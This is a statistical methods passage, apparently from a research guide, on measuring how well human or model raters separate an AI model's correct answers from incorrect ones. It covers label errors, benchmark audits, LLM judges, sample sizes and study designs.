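Take 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct, and suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The labeller marks 45 correct answers as incorrect and 5 incorrect answers as correct. The group labelled incorrect then has 140 answers, and 45 of them, or 32%, are actually correct. The group labelled correct remains almost pure. The factor is 855/860 + 95/140 − 1 = 0.67, so J falls by a third. The loss is smaller when incorrect answers are more common (arithmetic):

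| Base rate | Answers labelled incorrect that are really correct | J as a share of its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 90% |
| 70% | 11% | 87% |
| 90% | 32% | 67% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

J normally doesn't depend on the base rate, but with faulty labels it does. At a base rate of 95%, even a perfect rater would then get a J of only 0.50. A rater can seem to get worse as the model improves, because the same number of labelling mistakes makes up a larger share of the shrinking set of answers labelled incorrect.

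The direction of labelling mistakes also matters. Suppose 70% of answers are correct. If the labeller marks 10% of the correct answers as incorrect, J falls by 19%. If the labeller marks 10% of the incorrect answers as correct, J falls by only 4%. For an accurate model, it therefore makes sense to recheck the answers labelled incorrect first, as long as the choice of which answers to recheck does not depend on the ratings.

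Labelling mistakes that correlate with the ratings are more dangerous. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are correct and the rater accepts 60% of both correct and incorrect answers, so J is 0. The labeller is persuaded by some of the same explanations and labels 54 of the 180 accepted wrong answers (30%) as correct, but makes no other mistakes. The rater has then accepted 474 of the 754 answers labelled correct (63%) and 126 of the 246 labelled incorrect (51%). The measured J is 0.12, although the rater can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

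Only 5.4% of the labels are wrong in this example, about as many as in the table, so we can't tell from the overall error rate whether J is too low or too high. Collecting more labels from the same labeller would only make the false result look more certain. To find the direction of the error, we can sort the answers into four groups, by rating and by label, and have a better source recheck a random sample from each group. If incorrect answers are mislabelled much more often when the rater accepted them, the labels are not independent of the ratings.

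### Recent audits of reference answers

Error rates of 5% are optimistic for some well-known benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. In the hardest group, 19 of the original 50 problems were corrected or removed (our calculation).

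Errors in 42% of the problems do not mean that 42% of the labels were wrong, because a model that fails a problem usually fails both the old and the corrected version. Only a correct answer is likely to change its label, so the mistakes mostly put correct answers into the group labelled incorrect. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's announcement, fits this pattern. It reports that the new version raised scores and left the ranking of the models broadly similar. But a stable ranking is no evidence that J would be stable, because the old key would have made a rater who accepted those mislabelled correct answers look gullible.

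SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that GPT-5.2 partly remembered, had already been through a careful check. Three experts had reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI selected 500 of them in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

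- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description did not mention. One imported a function by name, so any solution that used a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

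The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It works out to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, which is still large compared with the roughly 96 failures left by the highest score at the time, 80.9%. Not all 82 faulty problems are among those failures, because some models passed faulty tests after seeing the solutions in training. But many of the programs labelled incorrect were probably correct, so anyone who used these labels to measure whether ratings separate correct from incorrect programs would have compared correct programs with a mix of correct and incorrect ones.

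OpenAI audited only problems with frequent failures, so it was also unlikely to find tests that let wrong programs pass. It did find some in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had recommended as a replacement. Engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little, so incomplete programs could pass, while the models found this in only 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

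Labels can also go wrong when researchers transfer them from one task to another. Kayser and colleagues studied a dataset in which the model has to classify a sentence about a photograph as true, false or undecided. Its makers had taken the labels from an older dataset that used a caption instead of the photograph. A caption about a couple getting married leaves it undecided whether they are inside a church, but other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding. In a sample of 535 items, 39% of the "undecided" labels were wrong for this reason, and the researchers had people relabel the test data. Some difficulty remained. When three of the researchers labelled 100 items themselves, all three agreed on only 54.

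### Choosing a source of labels

The main sources of gold labels differ in what they check and in the mistakes they are likely to make:

| Source | What it checks | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches a stored one | Wrong keys and unexpected wording make correct answers count as incorrect; lucky guesses count as correct |
| Tests for programs | Whether the program behaves as required in selected cases | Strict tests fail correct programs; tests with gaps pass incorrect ones |
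| Formal proof | Whether every step follows, checked by a computer | The formal statement may not match the original question |
| Experts without a time limit | Whether the answer holds up under detailed examination | Disagreement about borderline cases; a persuasive explanation may mislead them |

Answer keys and tests take little effort to apply and, once written, give the same label regardless of the explanation. Where they exist and someone has audited a sample, they are the best choice for measuring discrimination. But they check only the result. If a model reaches the right answer by a faulty argument, a rater who notices the fault and rejects the answer gets a lower J. For multiple-choice questions, where guessing often succeeds, researchers can have experts examine the explanations of some correct answers to see how often the argument is faulty.

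A formal proof gives the strongest label because a computer checks every step. But few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal version, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. Failing to prove an answer doesn't show that it is wrong, so answers without a proof may stay unlabeled unless there is another source of labels.

Experts can judge almost any answer, but they take a long time. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. Researchers who use such labels should set the threshold for correctness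 before grading begins and report J twice, once with the borderline cases counted as correct and once with them counted as incorrect. Dropping these cases would usually make the rater look better, since an answer that experts disagree about is probably hard for the rater too.

### When there is no reliable source

Many of the questions on which people most want help, such as a legal judgement or a medical opinion on an unusual case, have no answer key, and experts disagree about them. A model is the obvious labeller because it can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors can distort the measured J. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model judge that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of incorrect responses. If we used its verdicts as gold labels for another rater, and its mistakes were unrelated to that rater's, a true J of 0.40 would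 appear as 0.25 when 50% of the answers are correct and as 0.16 when 90% are (arithmetic). If the same explanations swayed both the judge and the rater, J could instead come out too high.

A judge's leniency can also depend on the examples in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts among those examples. With mostly "yes" examples, the measured accuracy on one set of video questions rose by 26.8 points, and the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human consensus. With mostly "no" examples, the judge stayed close to the consensus. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make individual verdicts reliable.

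A small set of human labels can repair much of this damage. We sort the answers into four groups by rating and by the model's label, have people label a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size, as in the correction for verification bias. The model's labels are used only to sort the answers, so their mistakes can't bias the result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) demonstrates a related correction with a constructed example. A student tests whether instructions to write plainly improve a system's responses. The judge gives longer responses higher ratings, and plain responses are shorter, so the student finds no effect. After a correction based on human labels, the improvement becomes visible. The method works even though the judge is still biased, as long as the responses for human labelling are chosen at random and labelled well.

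Using a judge may save little human work. Choi and colleagues took 56 pairs of a model and a judge on exam questions and compared how many human labels were needed to estimate the model's accuracy with and without the judge. The judge reduced the number of labels in only 6 pairs, although most judges were fairly accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers directly. On a second set of questions, about images, no judge saved any labels. Their calculation is for a model's accuracy, not another rater's J, but the same problem affects both because a judge that accepts most wrong answers gives little information about which answers are wrong.

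If even human labels are doubtful, researchers can test the raters on similar questions that have reliable answers. A study of legal explanations could use cases that a court has since decided, and a study of forecasts could wait for the outcomes. The raters must not know the results. Decided cases may also be easier than open ones. Alternatively, several experts can independently judge each answer without seeing the explanation, and researchers can report the result as agreement with expert opinion. This is a weaker claim than saying that the ratings separate correct from incorrect answers, because experts and raters may share a mistaken belief.

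## How many labelled answers are needed, and how should uncertainty be reported?

Even with perfect gold labels, a measured J or AUC depends on which answers were sampled. It is hard to guess how much it would vary from the sample size, because 200 answers can be enough for one model and far too few for a more accurate one.

### The scarcer kind of answer sets the precision

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample would give. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give this formula:

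SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random correct answers both get a higher rating than a random incorrect one. Q₂ is the chance that one random correct answer gets a higher rating than two random incorrect ones. For planning, Hanley and McNeil use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The next table applies the formula to an AUC of 0.60 and adds the standard error of J for a rater who accepts 80% of correct and 40% of incorrect answers (arithmetic):

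| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Standard error of the AUC | Standard error of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.027 | 0.050 |

The first two samples both have 200 answers, but the second gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.77 for the AUC, which includes both chance and fairly good discrimination. Adding correct answers would hardly narrow that interval, because every pair contains one of the same ten incorrect answers, and this keeps the standard error above 0.08 however many we add. We calculate that, to match the precision of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, a random sample needs about 490 answers if the model is right 90% of the time and about 920 if it is right 95% of the time.

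Comparing two AUCs takes even more data. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 requires 191 correct and 191 incorrect answers in each condition, and a rise from 0.60 to 0.65 requires 775 of each. These numbers are calculated by Hanley and McNeil's method for a one-sided test at the 5% level. They apply when the two conditions use different answers. Using the same answers in both usually reduces the number needed, because differences between answers partly cancel out.

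The formula assumes no tied ratings, but it also works reasonably well for short scales. For one radiologist's five-point ratings of 109 brain scans, the standard error was 0.032 when calculated directly from the data and 0.031 from the formula. Planning is less certain than this suggests, because nobody knows the AUC beforehand. Blume (2009) warns in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve* that such projections are very sensitive to the assumed variance.

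### Including extra incorrect answers

Researchers can enrich the sample by including a larger share of incorrect answers than the model normally gives. Suppose an answer key marks 1,900 of a model's 2,000 answers correct and 100 incorrect. If raters judge all the incorrect answers and a random 300 of the correct ones, the standard error of the AUC is 0.031. Judging all 2,000 would take five times as many ratings and lower the standard error only to 0.027.

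Enrichment reduces the number of ratings needed but not the number of gold labels, because someone first has to find the 100 errors. Where labels are expensive, researchers can label more of the answers that look doubtful, such as those where the model's repeated attempts disagree, and weight each labelled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

If researchers draw at random from the correct answers and from the incorrect ones, enriching the sample with incorrect answers doesn't distort the acceptance rates, J or the AUC. It does distort measures that depend on the base rate, such as the share of accepted answers that are correct. For the rater who accepts 80% of correct and 40% of incorrect answers, that share works out to 86% in the enriched sample and 97% in normal use.

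Enrichment may also change how people rate. Someone who finds a mistake in one of every four answers will probably become more suspicious than someone who finds one in every twenty. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends that radiology readers not be told how common the disease is in the sample, but they may still notice. A change in leniency affects the two acceptance rates more than the AUC.

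If a model is the rater and its ratings cost little, the sample it rates doesn't need to be enriched. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, a study of mammograms, measured the AI system's AUC on the full source datasets and separately analysed the enriched sample that radiologists read. The same division would work for explanations, with a model rating every answer and people rating only some.

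### Why 2,000 ratings may be worth only 540

Suppose that ten people each judge the same 200 answers. One persuasive mistake can fool all ten of them, and one trusting person may accept nearly everything, so their 2,000 verdicts are not independent. For a simple average such as an acceptance rate, we can calculate the loss with the design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to evaluations of language models:

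design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of ratings per answer and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same answer. With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 2,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 540 independent ones. Collecting 100 ratings per answer would raise that number only to about 650.

Shared questions have a similar effect. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined the scores of Anthropic's models on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the shared passages.

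Sampling several answers to one question adds less information than asking new questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repetitions reduces it by more than two thirds. In the same example, asking 100 questions four times each therefore gives twice the variance of asking 400 questions once. A study of within-question discrimination has to accept this loss of precision because it needs several answers per question.

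### Resampling by question

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. To respect shared questions, we draw whole questions:

1. Draw as many questions as the study has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the answers and ratings that belong to each drawn question.
3. Calculate J or the AUC.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

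Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, whose uncertainty can be calculated from a formula with software such as *evalci* (2026). The bootstrap is more useful for an AUC or a difference between two J values. When comparing two conditions, the ratings from both should be included with each resampled question. Fiedler (2026) does this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* when comparing two models on the same questions.

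Resampling by question suits a model rater or a fixed panel of experts, because the interval then applies to new questions judged by the same raters. If the conclusion is about people in general, the interval must also account for the choice of raters. One way is to estimate the variance three times, resampling by question, by rater and by single verdict. The total variance is the sum of the first two estimates minus the third, because the first two both include the noise in individual verdicts. Resampling questions and raters together is simpler, but it can count this noise about three times when each person judges only a few of the answers.

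All these methods need enough questions and raters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters (here, questions or raters) for the usual clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates differences between raters and between questions directly. For accept-or-reject ratings, it can take this form:

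log-odds of acceptance = a + b × correct + rater effect + question effect

The rater effect captures leniency, and b measures discrimination. If the model uses the normal curve instead of log-odds, b is d′. Raters differ in how well they discriminate, so the model should let b vary between them, or the interval will be too narrow. Adding the condition and its interaction with correctness to the model shows whether explanations improve discrimination.

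Mixed models suit studies in which people judge different sets of answers and the sets vary in size, as often happens with crowdworkers. Their results are harder to interpret than a J, but we can convert them to a J by calculating predicted acceptance rates. Question difficulty needs the same care here as in a regression on graded ratings.

### Designs from radiology

Radiologists have long studied whether a new kind of scan helps doctors tell sick patients from healthy ones. Their multi-reader multi-case studies have several doctors read many scans. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe five designs, which we can adapt by replacing doctors with raters, patients with answers, and kinds of scan with conditions, such as showing or hiding the explanation:

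| Design | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Every rater judges every answer in every condition | Raters and answers are scarce, and memory is not a problem |
| Each condition has different raters but the same answers | Raters would remember the answers, or the conditions are groups of people, such as chemists and laypeople |
| Each condition has different answers but the same raters | An answer can appear in only one condition |
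| Each rater has a separate set of answers and judges it in every condition | Raters have little time, but labelled answers are plentiful |
| Several groups each have their own raters and answers, and everyone in a group judges all its answers in every condition | A compromise between the first and fourth designs |

In the first design, radiologists often wait at least a month before seeing the same case again. A wait that long is rarely practical with crowdworkers, and an explanation may be easier to remember than a scan.

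The number of raters matters as much as the number of answers. Hillis and Schartz used data from five radiologists, who had looked for aortic tears on two kinds of scan, to plan a study. A study with five radiologists would need 213 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC, and one with six would need 170. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

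These numbers are for conclusions that extend to other radiologists and other patients. If the conclusions were only about the same five radiologists, 126 patients would be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for the broader conclusions and complain that authors often don't specify whom their results apply to. A language model counts as one rater no matter how many times it is run, so the result applies only to that model with that prompt.

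These methods suit graded ratings from which an AUC can be calculated for each rater. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* uses one of them for the AUC and mixed models for the yes-or-no decisions. The same split makes sense for ratings of explanations.

### One AUC for everyone or one for each rater?

Suppose that a lenient rater gives only 6s and 7s, while a strict one gives only 2s and 3s. Each gives the higher of their two marks to 70% of correct and 30% of incorrect answers, so each has an AUC of 0.70. If we pool their ratings, the result depends on who judged which answers (invented example, calculated with half credit for ties):

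| Answers judged | Average AUC per rater | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater judges 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Lenient rater: 80 correct, 20 incorrect; strict rater: 20 correct, 80 incorrect | 0.70 | 0.86 |

In the first row, half of the pairs compare a rating by one person with a rating by the other. These pairs reflect only which rater is more lenient, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5. In the second row, the lenient rater happened to get most of the correct answers, so the difference in leniency raises the AUC as if the raters were separating correct from incorrect answers.

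To measure how well people tell correct from incorrect answers, we should calculate an AUC for each rater and average the results. If each rater judges only a few answers, we can instead compare pairs of correct and incorrect answers judged by the same person and average over all pairs. The pooled AUC is appropriate when a system applies one threshold to all ratings, whoever gave them, but answers must then be assigned to raters as they would be in actual use.

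Researchers can also average the ratings of each answer and calculate the AUC of the averages. *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance*, a study of tissue images, did this with five readers and found an AUC of 0.92. A panel of five may do better than most of its members because their errors partly cancel out, so this number would be a poor guide to how well a single reader of an explanation can judge an answer.

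### Combining a few gold labels with many automatic ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that uses a small set of gold labels to correct the bias in a large number of automatic ones. In the version given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate of an average, such as the share of correct answers, is:

estimate = λ × average automatic label of the unlabelled answers + average of (gold label − λ × automatic label) among the labelled answers

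"Unlabelled" here means without a gold label. The weight λ determines how much the automatic labels count, and setting it to 0 ignores them. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automatic labels are biased. In large samples, a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the gold labels alone.

To get J, we estimate the share of correct answers separately among accepted and rejected ones. Suppose that a rater accepts half of 2,200 answers and that a model judge labels all of them. People label a random 200, of which the rater accepted 100 (invented example with λ = 1):

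| | Accepted by the rater | Rejected by the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to the judge, 2,000 unlabelled answers | 90% | 60% |
| Correct according to the judge, 200 labelled answers | 88% | 62% |
| Correct according to people, same 200 answers | 74% | 60% |
| Corrected estimate | 90 + (74 − 88) = 76% | 60 + (60 − 62) = 58% |

The judge's labels would give a J of 0.40, but the corrected J is 0.20. The judge labels incorrect answers as correct mainly when the rater accepted them, presumably because the same explanations misled both.

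*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires people to label a random subset of answers, chosen independently of both the true and automatic labels. Newer methods relax this requirement. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers label some answers with a higher probability, as long as they know each probability, and extends the method to averages over pairs, such as the AUC. The best answers to label are those where a wrong automatic label would change the result most, which are not always those where the automatic label is most uncertain.

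*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for estimating averages: with many unlabelled answers, the fraction of gold labels saved is about the squared correlation between automatic and gold labels. For yes-or-no labels, this is phi squared. By this rule, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones would save 38% of the labels at a base rate of 50%, but only 15% at a base rate of 95%. In the example above, the relevant correlations are those within the accepted answers and within the rejected answers, so a judge that merely agrees with the rater saves no labels.

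*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 gold labels for the method, citing evidence that with very few labels the correction can do worse than using the gold labels alone. That minimum is for simple comparisons, but an estimate of J has to be corrected in two groups.

Each model in a comparison needs some gold labels of its own until there is good evidence that the judge's error rates are similar for all of them. A correction estimated from one model's answers can be badly wrong for another's. In Fiedler's study of MMLU-Pro questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3. The two values were closer in mathematics, at 0.52 and 0.40. Because the correction divides by J, small differences between models can cause large errors, and one comparison in the study favoured the less accurate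 model with high confidence.

### A worked design

The numbers below are calculated for a study that tests whether people can tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones after reading its explanations.

**Sample.** The model answers each exam question several times, until 300 questions have at least one correct and one incorrect answer. For each of these questions, we draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, which gives 600 answers. Since every question contributes equally to both acceptance rates, question difficulty can't produce a positive J. The sample excludes questions that the model always gets wrong, so these need a separate sample.

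We recruit 120 people, who each judge 20 answers to 20 different questions. Ten answers come with an explanation and ten without, and each set has five correct and five incorrect answers. We assign answers at random so that two people judge each answer in each condition. Nobody learns how many answers are correct.

The gold labels come from the answer key. Before the study starts, two experts check the key for all 300 questions without seeing the explanations or the model's answers. We replace any question on which they can't agree.

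The primary measure is J when participants see the explanation, calculated from their verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". The gain over the answer-only condition is a secondary measure. Participants also state their confidence, so we can calculate an AUC from pairs of answers judged by the same person.

Each condition has 1,200 verdicts. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer is 0.3 and people's true J values have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval is about ±0.07 for J and ±0.09 for the gain, so the study could easily miss a gain of 0.05. We calculate the final intervals from the variances by question, by rater and by verdict, and publish them with both acceptance rates.

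**No discrimination.** A result that isn't significantly different from 0 is not enough, because a small study would usually produce one. Hillis and Schartz recommend looking at whether the interval still contains differences large enough to matter. Before collecting data, we therefore decide on the smallest J that would be useful, here 0.10:

| 95% interval for J (examples) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
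| 0.12 to 0.26 | People discriminate well enough to be useful |
| 0.02 to 0.09 | People discriminate, but too little to be useful |
| −0.06 to 0.08 | No useful discrimination |
| −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| −0.20 to −0.06 | People accept incorrect answers more often than correct ones |

If the true J is 0, this design has about an 80% chance of producing an interval with an upper limit below 0.10. With half as many questions and people, the chance would be only about 50%, and the study would probably be inconclusive even though the explanations gave people no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
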